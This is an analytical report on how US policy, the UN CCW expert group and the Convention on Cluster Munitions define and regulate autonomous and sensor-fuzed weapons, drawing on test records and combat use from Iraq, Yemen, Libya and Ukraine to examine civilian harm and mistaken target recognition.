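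Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, objects that a national policy is not a substitute for international law. A clearer definition of a target group would not meet that objection, because the department can rewrite its own directive at any time.

A rewrite may be close. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, instructed the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September. Just Security published its proposals while the review was pending. It also links the interest in definitions to a February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which partly concerned the use of Anthropic's Claude model in fully autonomous weapons. Any update would supersede the 2023 definitions, so anyone applying them should first check for a newer version.

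### The UN characterisation

From 2024 to 2026, the CCW expert group worked on a set of "elements" that a future international instrument might contain. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft and revised it as governments responded. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as he told diplomats the following week at a United Nations session preparing for the Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties.

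Paragraph 25 of that report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. In den Bosch called the description a "working characterization". At its core is the capability to identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Three subparagraphs qualify it:

- Subparagraph A has two sentences. Under the inclusion sentence, a weapon can still be autonomous if people have fixed a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Under the exclusion sentence, it falls outside the description if the attackers have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets".
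- Subparagraph B concerns effects. A system can count as "lethal" even if a particular use only damages an object.
- Subparagraph C leaves governments free to change the description later.

Subparagraph B matters for anti-vehicle weapons because a government could otherwise argue that a munition aimed at tanks is not lethal. South Korea wanted to add a mention of lethal force to the opening of the paragraph. Panama, Ireland and New Zealand resisted or were wary of such additions, partly because the changes would narrow a compromise that had taken years to reach.

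### How "identify" disappeared and returned

In his draft of 12 May 2025, in den Bosch removed "identify" from the definition, which then described a weapon that can "select and engage" a target, the same two verbs the Americans use. The argument continued into the group's session that September. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists revised versions of the definition from 3 and 4 September and a further note from the Chair on the weapon's critical functions from 5 September. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reports that delegations also discussed new wording from the ICRC on 5 September.

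The word returned in the GGE on LAWS's draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025). That draft described a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. It also introduced an early form of subparagraph A, under which a system would still be covered if a human operator had set the target's parameters. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that In den Bosch presented the changes to observers at an online meeting on 28 January 2026.

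Removing "identify" from "identify, select and engage" could broaden the definition, because a weapon would have to meet two requirements instead of three. If a person recognised the target on a screen and the weapon did everything else, only the shorter version would cover it. This difference matters a good deal if selection means only the choice that follows recognition, but it disappears if recognising a target is part of selecting it, as the ICRC treated it in 2015.

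Restoring "identify" also created a possible loophole for sensor-fuzed munitions. A government could have argued that engineers identify the target when they write the target profile, and that the sensor only finds a matching object. Neither the CBU-105 nor Harpy would then identify anything, so neither would be autonomous. The early subparagraph A rules out this argument because a target profile is a set of parameters that people have fixed, so it makes sense to treat the two changes as a pair.

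The American directive does not separate identifying a target from selecting one, because the department defines target selection as the "identification" of a target or group for engagement. A diplomat who uses "select" in the American sense therefore includes identification, which the UN text lists as a separate task.

### The argument over groups

The December 2025 draft had no exclusion sentence, but by June 2026 the draft that Sari quotes excluded cases in which personnel determine "the specific target or group of targets". For the last session, in den Bosch suggested adding another "specific" before "group", and governments then spent part of their remaining time debating where the word should go. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) includes a transcript of that debate.

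Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh, like the ICRC, preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that a weapon aimed at a "specific group" could still pick out the individual targets inside it, whereas "specific targets" would mean that a human had determined each one. South Korea considered a second "specific" before "targets" redundant and was willing to rely on a shared understanding instead. Spain thought the extra word added nothing but could accept it where in den Bosch had proposed it.

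The order of the words matters. Suppose a scout reports a tank company in a wood without counting the tanks. The scout has found a specific group, but not a set of specific targets, because nobody knows which tanks belong to it. In version A the operator can see the vehicles, so either wording might fit. Even then, a lorry that joined the column unnoticed would not be one of the specific targets, although someone could loosely call it part of the group.

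Ireland objected to the exclusion sentence, which it saw as a loophole. An operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the larger the area it covers. Ireland, New Zealand and Panama supported Brazil's proposed addition, which Panama said would refer to the moment and circumstances of the attack. Germany, which wanted a broad definition, was still studying the proposal but thought it might reassure those who feared that excluding fire-and-forget weapons would make the description too narrow.

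Version B shows why Brazil's approach would be better than a simple limit on search time. A CBU-105 searches for only a few seconds, so it would satisfy almost any such limit. In Version B, the information ages during the 20 minutes before release. A rule based on the circumstances at the moment of attack could account for that.

In den Bosch kept the phrase "specific group of targets" and explained it on the record shortly before the group adopted the report. According to an automatic UN transcript, it means a grouping that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined". His example was a particular formation that they had identified. If people choose only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to engage, their choice does not exclude the system from the characterisation.

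The UN explanation is very close to the American account of a specific target group, and even uses the same example of a formation. But it is clearer about who may select the target. The American definition requires selection by "an operator", whom the department defines as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. When a BONUS gun crew fires on somebody else's report, it is more natural to say that the observer or the commander selected the column than that the crew did, and the UN explanation allows for any of them.

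In den Bosch's exclusion sentence requires the attackers to have determined a group. Unlike the American condition on the acquisition basket, it does not require that the group probably still be there when the sensors switch on. In version B, the attackers have determined a particular column, so they appear to satisfy the exclusion sentence even if the column left ten minutes ago. The American wording is therefore stricter on this point, although the United States opposed a binding treaty.

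### A capability that depends on use

The explanation also contains a problem that governments did not resolve. In den Bosch stated that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows in the paragraph, so the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He noted that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose or primary function. But inspecting a weapon cannot reveal whether the attackers have determined a specific group, because that depends on what they do when they use it.

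The CBU-105 illustrates the conflict because the bomb is identical in all three versions of the column case. Its warheads can engage vehicles that nobody has picked out, as in version C. If the whole paragraph classifies weapons by capability, the CBU-105 is an autonomous weapon even in version A, where the operator is looking at the column. If the exclusion sentence applies to each use, it falls outside the characterisation in A and inside it in C.

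| Version | US directive | UN text, judged by capability | UN text, judged by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: operator sees the column | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| B: report is 20 minutes old | Semi-autonomous if the crew looks again and finds the column; otherwise doubtful | Autonomous | Probably not autonomous, even if the column has gone |
| C: nobody has seen any vehicles | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

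The capability reading follows in den Bosch's words most closely, and it lets a government classify a weapon when it buys it, before anybody knows how crews will use it. But it makes the exclusion sentence largely redundant. Nearly any munition that searches after launch can engage an object its user did not choose, because its seeker responds to whatever matches. Only a weapon that cannot attack without a human choice of target, such as a missile that must lock on before launch, would clearly remain excluded. That missile would not need a special sentence to exclude it, because it does not select its own target.

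The debate is evidence for the other reading. Ireland feared a loophole for systems whose operators assess the target in advance, and some delegations worried about the exclusion of fire-and-forget weapons. Neither concern makes much sense if the definition covers these systems anyway because of what they can do. Delegations seem to have expected the exclusion sentence to remove some weapons based on how people use them.

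Judging by use also creates a problem, because a bomb in a warehouse then has no classification. Some rules apply before any attack, and a government needs to know by then whether they cover a weapon. The December 2025 draft, for instance, would have had states refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully, and test and review autonomous weapons before deployment.

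One solution would be to let capability decide which weapons are subject to the duties on design, testing and purchase, and to let the exclusion sentence affect only the rules for a particular attack. The CBU-105 would then be tested as a potentially autonomous weapon, and a crew that could see the column would face fewer additional restrictions than a crew in C. New Zealand came close to this when it asked that any exclusion be narrow and not exempt such weapons from other relevant safeguards. The solution seems workable, but the position in den Bosch put on the record treats a system as either inside the characterisation or outside it.

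Weapons with software limits would remain hard to classify. Just Security describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones as able to carry out a whole attack by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still make the final decision on each strike. If a software setting enforces this, it is debatable whether the drone "is capable of" attacking alone. A setting that a technician can change in a few minutes does not seem enough to make the drone incapable. A requirement for a human decision that engineers had built permanently into the weapon would be a much better reason to exclude it.

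Meeting the characterisation would not make a weapon illegal. The December 2025 draft prohibited autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it mainly called for human judgement and control, through measures such as limits on target types, duration and area, and mechanisms for deactivation or self-destruction. The CBU-105 already searches a small area for a short time and has a self-destruct mechanism. A government that has such bombs could therefore accept the broader reading without necessarily giving them up.

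### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group could only make recommendations. The Review Conference, a meeting of the CCW's 128 parties in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, had the power to decide what to do with the group's text. The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to begin negotiating a binding treaty at once. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that they proposed twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A protocol is a treaty attached to the main convention and binds the states that join it. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of fifteen days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

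The conference kept Schialer's date but dropped the promise of a protocol. Governments agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that they postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is complete.

The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and said existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Its delegation had explained this position in September, supporting human control in principle but wanting each state to choose its own methods. JURIST attributes the talks' failure to opposition from major military powers, including both countries, while the Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse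 in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), focuses on Russian objections that a final all-night session failed to overcome.

At the September preparatory meeting, Austria warned that another mandate merely to discuss the issue would solve nothing. Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the expert group's report and could win broad support, and China favoured further rules within the convention on terms that all parties could accept. Neither demanded a binding treaty in those statements. Türkiye had joined the consensus at the end of the expert group's work on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, and argued that they should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

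JURIST reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That support has limited force because the body works by consensus. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

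The ICRC had warned beforehand, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), against weakening paragraph 25. It also wanted two rules that the draft elements lacked: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Unlike a tank, a bus that troops use for a day can return to civilian service before a weapon strikes it. Under the second rule, a munition with a target profile for tanks could remain lawful, while one meant to attack any vehicle that might be carrying soldiers could not.

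The new mandate gives governments two years to take up these proposals and decide whether to classify a weapon by its capability or its use. Subparagraph C allows them to change the characterisation, but any of the 128 parties can block the result.

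## Recognition by fixed sensor criteria: treaty tests and combat record

Once a crew has released a sensor-fuzed munition, however governments classify it, only its sensors and stored target profile distinguish enemy vehicles from everything else on the ground. The result can differ from what the operator intended in three ways. A submunition can miss a real target because it never passes over the vehicle or because its sensors do not recognise it. It can strike something that matches the profile but is not a lawful target, such as a civilian lorry. Or it can find no target and fail to destroy itself, leaving a dud (an unexploded warhead) on the ground. A miss mostly hurts the side that fired, a mistaken strike hurts people nearby during the attack, and a dud can kill a civilian months later.

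A looser profile means fewer misses but more mistaken strikes. Adding a second sensor helps if both must agree, as they do in BONUS. Suppose a heat test passes 95 per cent of tanks and 20 per cent of lorries, and a shape test does the same. If their errors are unrelated, about 90 per cent of tanks but only 4 per cent of lorries will pass both. The real gain is probably smaller, because lorries with large, hot engines also tend to be large, which makes them more likely to pass both tests.

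Improving these sensors cannot prevent every mistaken strike. An ambulance built on the hull of an armoured personnel carrier matches the heat and shape in the target profile, and so does a tank whose crew is surrendering. The law protects the ambulance and the crew, but the profile has no criterion for medical use or surrender.

### The five conditions

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments adopted in 2008, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions. It defines these as munitions designed to release explosive submunitions that weigh less than 20 kg each. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that meets all of five conditions:

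1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
3. Each is "designed to detect and engage a single target object".
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which makes it inoperable when an essential part, such as the battery, runs out.

Jenzen-Jones applied these conditions to five munitions. The table shows the results for the CBU-105, BONUS, SMArt 155 and the Russian RBK-500 SPBE-D bomb.

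| Condition | CBU-105 | BONUS | SMArt 155 | RBK-500 SPBE-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | No (40) | Yes (2) | Yes (2) | No (15) |
| More than 4 kg each | No (3.4 kg) | Yes (6.5 kg) | Yes (6–7 kg) | Yes (17.3 kg) |
| Single target object | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-deactivation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
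| Exempt from the ban | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The manufacturer, Textron, does not regard the forty warheads as submunitions. If only the ten canisters counted, the bomb might fall outside the treaty's definition of a cluster munition, because each canister weighs 29 kg and the ceiling is 20 kg. Jenzen-Jones rejects this reading. The treaty defines an explosive submunition as anything that a cluster munition releases to do its job and that works by detonating an explosive charge, and the warheads fit that definition.

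Because of its number and weight limits, the treaty can treat weapons with identical sensors differently. A CBU-105 canister dropped by itself would carry only four warheads, but the treaty would still ban it because each warhead is about 600 grams too light. The Russian bomb has too many submunitions to be exempt, but according to Jenzen-Jones, a Russian rocket that carries five of the same type is exempt.

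Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) words the condition about a single target object as "a target that is a single object". This excludes bomblets that explode wherever they land, but it does not require a sensor to tell a tank from a civilian lorry, since a lorry is also a single object.

### The case for the exemption and against it

The negotiators stated their purpose in the article itself, which refers to avoiding "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The *2008 Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions*, from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, traces the talks through Lima, Vienna and Wellington to Dublin. The aim was to prohibit cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians", and never to ban every weapon that releases smaller ones. A common American cluster bomb scatters 202 bomblets over an area,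 and some of them fail to explode, whereas a BONUS shell releases two submunitions, which fire only if something matches their sensor criteria. The exemption also allowed Germany, France and Sweden to join the treaty without giving up shells that their own companies make.

Selection by sensor therefore counts as a safeguard in this treaty, whereas in the CCW talks the same ability brings a weapon within the description of an autonomous weapon. The two positions are compatible because a submunition that ignores an empty field is plainly better than a bomblet that explodes in it, but may still be worse than a person who looks at the road before firing. BONUS could thus be exempt under one treaty and restricted under another because of the same feature.

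Jenzen-Jones quotes a 2009 objection by McGrath that nobody can show that the exemption's limits on the number and weight of submunitions reduce either area effects or the danger from duds. The limit on number is easy to get round because it applies to each munition, not each attack. The treaty permits an attack with twenty BONUS shells, which release forty submunitions, as many as one CBU-105. In defence of the limits, an inspector can count and weigh submunitions much more easily than check claims about how well their electronics work.

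Robert Gates, then US defense secretary, argued in 2008 that eliminating all cluster munitions would sometimes lead to more civilian deaths, because forces would use large numbers of ordinary bombs and shells instead. Jenzen-Jones adds that a cap on submunitions may mean firing more munitions for the same effect, with more chances of an aiming error. Both arguments are plausible, but neither comes with figures for sensor-fuzed weapons. It is at least odd that the treaty does not take delivery accuracy into account, even though the CBU-105 it bans has a guidance kit and the exempt shells do not.

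All five conditions concern design, and none sets a maximum failure rate, so a munition that met them would be exempt even if it often left duds. American policy, by contrast, allowed exports of cluster munitions from 2008 only if no more than 1 per cent of the submunitions remained unexploded "after arming", but set no limit on their number or weight. The Pentagon held that only the CBU-105 met this standard. Neither the treaty nor the American rule limits how often the sensors may mistake a lorry for a tank.

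The treaty's members opened a review conference in Vientiane, Laos, on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *3rd cluster munitions review conference opens in Laos* (2026). A Cambodian official later said that the conference had firmly condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). The condemnation does not cover BONUS and SMArt 155, because they are not cluster munitions under the treaty's definition.

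### What the tests measured

The best public figures on missed targets come from SADARM, an American artillery shell with two submunitions that also meets the five conditions. *Sense and Destroy Armor (SADARM)*, by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), covers trials up to 1998. The Army required submunitions to work 80 per cent of the time at all ranges. They worked 73 per cent of the time at 15 km, but 51 per cent at about 18 km in 1997 and 44 per cent (11 out of 25) the following year. In one 1997 trial, four of eleven shells never released their submunitions, and one of the four landed six kilometres short.

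In August 1998 soldiers in Alaska fired 120 shells from 19.4 km at real vehicles protected by countermeasures, but did not destroy the required number. Engineers had done much better in earlier trials, partly because they aimed using wind measurements from the target area. The soldiers had only weather data from near their guns, as they would in war, and wind carried some submunitions away from the vehicles. DOT&E judged the shell not operationally effective, and the Army stopped buying it in fiscal year 2000. Wind can also cause mistaken strikes by moving the search area off the ground that a commander has assessed.

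Tests of the CBU-105's predecessor, the same bomb without a guidance kit, went better. *Munitions Procurement* (1991), by the US government's audit office, GAO, reports on 27 tests with live warheads. On average the bomb destroyed about 60 per cent more vehicles per aircraft pass than the Air Force required, although it fell short in five tests. The evaluation's model enemy force included trucks as well as tanks and armoured carriers, so hitting a truck counted as a success and the tests could not show whether the weapon would avoid hitting a civilian one. At the time the warheads had only a heat sensor and fired at heat sources such as an engine compartment.

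Other auditors and testers found the trials narrow. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon* (1995) criticised the Air Force for relying mainly on low-level releases. DOT&E's *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)* (1998) said the bomb was effective only from low altitude and that some had opened too early. Engineers were then adding the guidance kit and the laser sensor. The laser should reduce mistakes, but the upgrade was also meant to detect cooler vehicles and "expand the current target set", which could make more civilian vehicles fit the target profile.

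A later Pentagon summary, also called *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, reports that the upgraded weapon met all its requirements in fiscal year 2002 and exceeded the requirement for average kills per target in a further test in 2004. It gives no figure for wrong objects struck. The programme's purpose was to destroy vehicles, so there may have been no requirement for that figure.

### Iraq and Ukraine

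American B-52 crews dropped the first CBU-105s in combat in April 2003, on a column of Iraqi tanks moving south from Baghdad. According to Burnham's US Air Force news report, *B-52 crews use 'smart-guided' cluster bomb*, they dropped six bombs on 2 April and destroyed the tanks. AFP's *US drops new hi-tech cluster bomb in Iraq* (2003) cites a military statement dating the attack a day earlier, and Aviation Week's *USAF* mentions an account with only two bombs. Whichever account is right, somebody had located a particular column, so this attack is closer to version A of the column case than to version C.

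A Human Rights Watch table lists 88 CBU-105s used in the 2003 war. They carried 3,520 warheads, about 1.4 per cent of the nearly 248,000 submunitions in the cluster bombs the table counts. John Knight, the air controller who requested sixteen CBU-105s near Kirkuk, thought they had destroyed more enemy vehicles than sixteen ordinary bombs could have, and said they had a "zero dud rate". Textron published his remarks. Jenzen-Jones notes that evidence from actual use clearly contradicts the claim about duds.

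The US Army also fired 108 SADARM shells in Iraq and counted 48 vehicles destroyed. The shells carried 216 submunitions, so roughly 22 per cent of the submunitions destroyed a vehicle. The totals do not show what happened to the other 168, which may have found nothing, missed, failed to work or hit something else. Two artillery officers wrote that commanders had asked for SADARM instead of massed artillery against stationary vehicles.

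BONUS and SMArt 155 had not been used in combat when Jenzen-Jones wrote in October 2021. Ukrainian artillery has fired both since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Much of the public evidence consists of videos that Ukrainian units chose to release. The videos show that the shells can destroy armoured vehicles in combat, but units have little reason to publish their misses, so the videos cannot be used to estimate how often the shells succeed or how often they hit the wrong target.

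### Yemen, 2015–16

A Saudi-led coalition began bombing Houthi forces in Yemen in March 2015. The Pentagon had ordered 1,300 CBU-105s for Saudi Arabia two years earlier, and the United Arab Emirates had its own supply. Human Rights Watch (2015) identified remains of the weapon within weeks, and by May 2016 it had counted at least six attacks with CBU-105s.

| Date | Place | People hurt | Unexploded warheads |
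|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2015 | Al-Shaaf, Saada | None known | None known |
| 27 April 2015 | Al-Amar, Saada | Two or three, of whom at least two were reportedly civilians | Several, still attached to canisters |
| 21 May 2015 | Sanhan, Sanaa | Ten guards, according to a witness | At least 20, according to the same witness |
| 29 June 2015 | Harf Sofian, Amran | None known | None known |
| 12 December 2015 | Al-Hayma, Hodaida | A woman and two children | None known |
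| 15 February 2016 | Quarry near Amran | None | Eight attached to canisters and one loose |

None of these attacks is known to have involved an armoured vehicle, and nobody documented a damaged one at any of the sites, though some may have escaped or been towed away. If crews released the bombs where they had no reason to expect armour, the attacks resemble version C, and their planners are more at fault than the sensors.

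The Hodaida attack shows how hard it is to work out what a sensor did. Villagers told Human Rights Watch (2016) that they saw about twenty parachutes descend on a military port 1.5 km away, followed by about twenty more. The wind blew some of the second group towards the village. Warheads hit several houses. Fragments wounded a four-year-old girl and her mother, and doctors had to amputate the mother's lower leg. Another warhead wounded a fifteen-year-old boy.

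Since a house is not shaped like a tank, the sensors may have matched a vehicle nearby, or the warheads may have flown into the walls or destroyed themselves beside them. Jenzen-Jones raises the unanswered question of whether a warhead still fires its armour-piercing slug when it destroys itself without finding a target. If it does, self-destruction reduces the number of duds, but the warhead shoots at whatever is underneath.

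The evidence about duds is much firmer. At Sanhan, a photographer saw at least eleven canisters. Each bomb carries ten, so aircraft must have dropped at least two bombs, with eighty warheads between them. If they dropped exactly two, the twenty unexploded warheads that the witness reported mean a dud rate of 25 per cent. For a dud rate of 1 per cent, the coalition would have had to drop fifty bombs on one compound.

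Textron's claimed failure rate of under 1 per cent could nevertheless be accurate by the American standard, which counts only warheads that fail after arming. A warhead that never leaves its canister never arms, and most of the failed warheads photographed in Yemen were still in their canisters. Such warheads are less likely to explode when disturbed, and bomb-disposal specialists who had handled them told Jenzen-Jones that they were "orders of magnitude safer" than other submunitions. Armed groups can still collect them and reuse the explosive.

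A more worrying account comes from an al-Amar resident who saw about forty parachutes and then heard some fifteen small explosions over the next two hours. If the explosions came from CBU-105 warheads, some warheads had failed to self-destruct or deactivate on time. But coalition aircraft made dozens of attacks in the area that day, so the resident may have heard something else.

In March 2015 the Saudi military spokesman denied using any cluster bombs. In January 2016 he told CNN that the coalition had used the CBU-105 once, in Hajjah governorate the previous April, "against vehicles" and not indiscriminately. The use he described does not match any of the six attacks in the table. A UAE diplomat said in April 2016 that the UAE was not using the weapon because the 2008 treaty bans it, although the country had not joined the treaty.

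Textron's spokesman, David Sylvestre, said the weapon targets armoured vehicles, not people, and that the company was not "in the plane dropping the bomb". US State Department officials acknowledged only "reports" of "alleged" use. American export terms forbade use where civilians were known to be present, and Human Rights Watch concluded that the coalition had apparently broken those terms. Textron has since stopped making the bomb.

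### The missing evidence on mistaken strikes

Mistaken strikes are much harder to establish than duds, which stay on the ground where people can photograph and count them. The warhead destroys itself as it fires, and nobody receives a record of what its sensors registered. An investigator who finds a burnt lorry has to work out whether a warhead misclassified it as a tank, fragments from a strike on something else hit it, or another weapon was responsible.

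The closest thing to a documented case from Yemen is a secondhand account. Several people near Hajjah told Human Rights Watch they had heard that cluster munitions hit a military truck with a family inside, some time between May and July 2015. A local news outlet reported a similar incident on 21 May. Nobody has confirmed that the weapon was a CBU-105. If it was, its sensors may have worked as intended, since the weapon is designed to find vehicles like military trucks and no heat or laser sensor could have detected who was inside.

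A low dud rate is not evidence that a weapon recognises its targets well. A warhead that destroys a civilian lorry counts as a success in the dud statistics because it exploded. A manufacturer could lower the dud rate by loosening the target profile, because more warheads would then fire at an object and fewer would depend on self-destruction.

Testers could measure mistaken recognition by placing buses, tractors and civilian lorries among the targets and counting how many the munition fires at. They would not need live warheads. DOT&E mentions captive-flight tests, in which an aircraft carries the sensor without releasing it, and such an aircraft could fly over ordinary traffic. If the sensor passed over 59 civilian vehicles without a match, testers could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate in those conditions was below 5 per cent. To show a rate below 1 per cent, they would need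 about 300. They would have to repeat the test on hot days, on cold nights and over different roads, since heat readings change with all three. Armed forces may well have such results and keep them secret, because an enemy who knew the profile could disguise its tanks to fall outside it.

Combat records could also help. Drones film much of the fighting in Ukraine, and a complete set of recordings, including the failures, would show what each BONUS or SMArt submunition struck. But few civilians drive near the front line, so even a record of striking only military vehicles would be weak evidence of how the same sensors would perform over a road with ordinary traffic.

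## Recognition by criteria learned from images

Engineers can write down the target profile of a CBU-105 warhead as a short list of limits on heat and shape. Some newer weapons instead carry a camera and a classifier, a program that sorts images into classes such as "tank" and "lorry". To make a classifier, people collect many pictures and label what each shows. Software then repeatedly adjusts the program's numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. In flight, the classifier gives each camera image a score for the class its users want to attack, and a score above some threshold counts as a match.

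People still name the class, choose the pictures and set the threshold. But nobody writes down which features make an image a match, and it is very hard to work them out afterwards from the classifier's learned weights. Suppose most training pictures of military lorries show muddy tracks, while most pictures of civilian lorries show tarmac. The classifier may then rely partly on the mud. It would still do well on similar pictures, so its makers might not discover the problem until it classified a farmer's lorry in a muddy field as military.

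### What changes in practice

An engineer who knows the limits set for a heat sensor can predict that a bus with a hot engine will fall within them. The only reliable way to find out whether an image classifier would identify the bus as a target is to test it on the bus. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn made a related point in a 2021 Verge article, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He said that a weapon that homes in on radar will not mistake a child for a target, because children do not carry powerful radars, but image recognition might mistake a child for a soldier. He cited research in which changing a single pixel changed what a program recognised. Researchers search for such pixels deliberately, so this is weak evidence of how classifiers would perform on ordinary roads, and Kallenborn called the rate of errors in real use an open question.

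A camera can also detect markings that heat and shape sensors miss, such as the red cross on an ambulance. Trainers could include pictures of marked ambulances and teach the classifier to reject them. A learned profile could therefore make fewer mistakes than a fixed one but still be harder to predict.

A classifier is harder to test than a heat sensor because testers do not know which conditions matter. They know to vary the temperature for a heat sensor, but a classifier might fail because of snow, an unusual paint colour or a low camera angle. Retraining also in effect creates a new profile. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who examines captured Russian drones, told Espreso that the software of one model changes almost weekly. Testers would have to repeat any test flights over civilian traffic for each version. Without those flights, it is hard to tell whether a retrained classifier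 differs enough to need a new review under the US directive.

Recognition is known to be less reliable in conditions unlike those in the training images. Gideon Weiss, a manager at the Israeli arms company Rafael, said in C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019) that recognition becomes more robust the better the data represent the real target. The Institute for the Study of War's 2025 assessment, *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*, found that drones of this kind generally still needed people to retrain them for new or complex environments. One Russian company sells equipment for retraining drones near the front on a unit's own footage, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, so armed forces evidently expect recognition to go out of date. The enemy also adapts, for example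 by camouflaging tanks, and retraining a classifier to recognise them could make it match more civilian vehicles too.

After an error, investigators may know more about what happened than they would with a CBU-105, but less about why. The CBU-105 leaves no record, whereas Weiss said that the aircraft carrying Rafael's bomb stores video or still images of the bomb's approach up to impact. But a classifier gives only a score, while a fixed profile and a record of the sensor readings would let an engineer say which limits the object met. Investigators who recover the software can run it on other pictures to see what matches. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that, in one 2026 case, Ukrainian investigators found readable, unencrypted recognition software in a drone's wreckage.

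### SPICE-250 and Kargu-2

The SPICE-250 is a glide bomb with a range of about 100 km. In June 2019 Rafael announced that it had tested automatic target recognition on the bomb (Valpolini, 2019, *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250*). Nearly all the public evidence about this feature comes from Rafael.

According to Donald's *Spice-250 Gets AI Update*, the pilot assigns the bomb a target type shortly before release. Rafael says the bomb can then pick out a convoy of interest from other vehicles. Weiss told C4ISRNET that the bomb's users set the minimum recognition probability. This involves the same trade-off between missed targets and mistaken strikes as a fixed profile. A crew can cancel the attack or redirect the bomb until a few seconds before impact. In version A of the column case, the crew could therefore watch the video and call off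 the strike if a lorry appeared, which a CBU-105 crew cannot do.

It is less clear what happens if the bomb cannot find the target a person chose. Weiss left that to the users' rules, and the bomb could be upgraded to select a second target automatically if enough customers wanted it. Weiss also said flight tests had "proven the robustness" of the recognition, but gave no error rates.

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that dives onto its target. STM has advertised its machine-learning software for use against vehicles and people. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that in 2020 forces allied with the Tripoli government hunted down convoys and retreating fighters with remotely operated drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel said the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data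 connectivity between the operator and the munition".

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied this. According to EurAsian Times, citing Nikkei Asia, he said that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel until the strike. Turkish military sources in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) confirmed several uses in Libya but said that the drones flew themselves only as far as the target area, where operators decided whether to strike. The Turkish official İsmail Demir also denied autonomous attacks, though TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying that the capability was technologically possible.

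The panel's wording leaves unclear whether the drones selected their own targets. A drone can attack without a data link because it searches for a target by itself, or because an operator locked it onto a target before the link dropped. The panel called the capability "fire, forget and find", which suggests a search, but Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. Among experts who spoke to The Verge, Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" autonomous use, while Jack McDonald of King's College London said that nobody outside necessarily knew. Kallenborn also observed that a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside in either mode.

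### The Russian V2U

The evidence for the V2U, a small Russian winged drone, is stronger. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said its key feature was an ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) treats this as a claim by one side in the war. It dates the first known combat use to February 2025 and adds that a person could also fly the drone manually over a mobile phone network.

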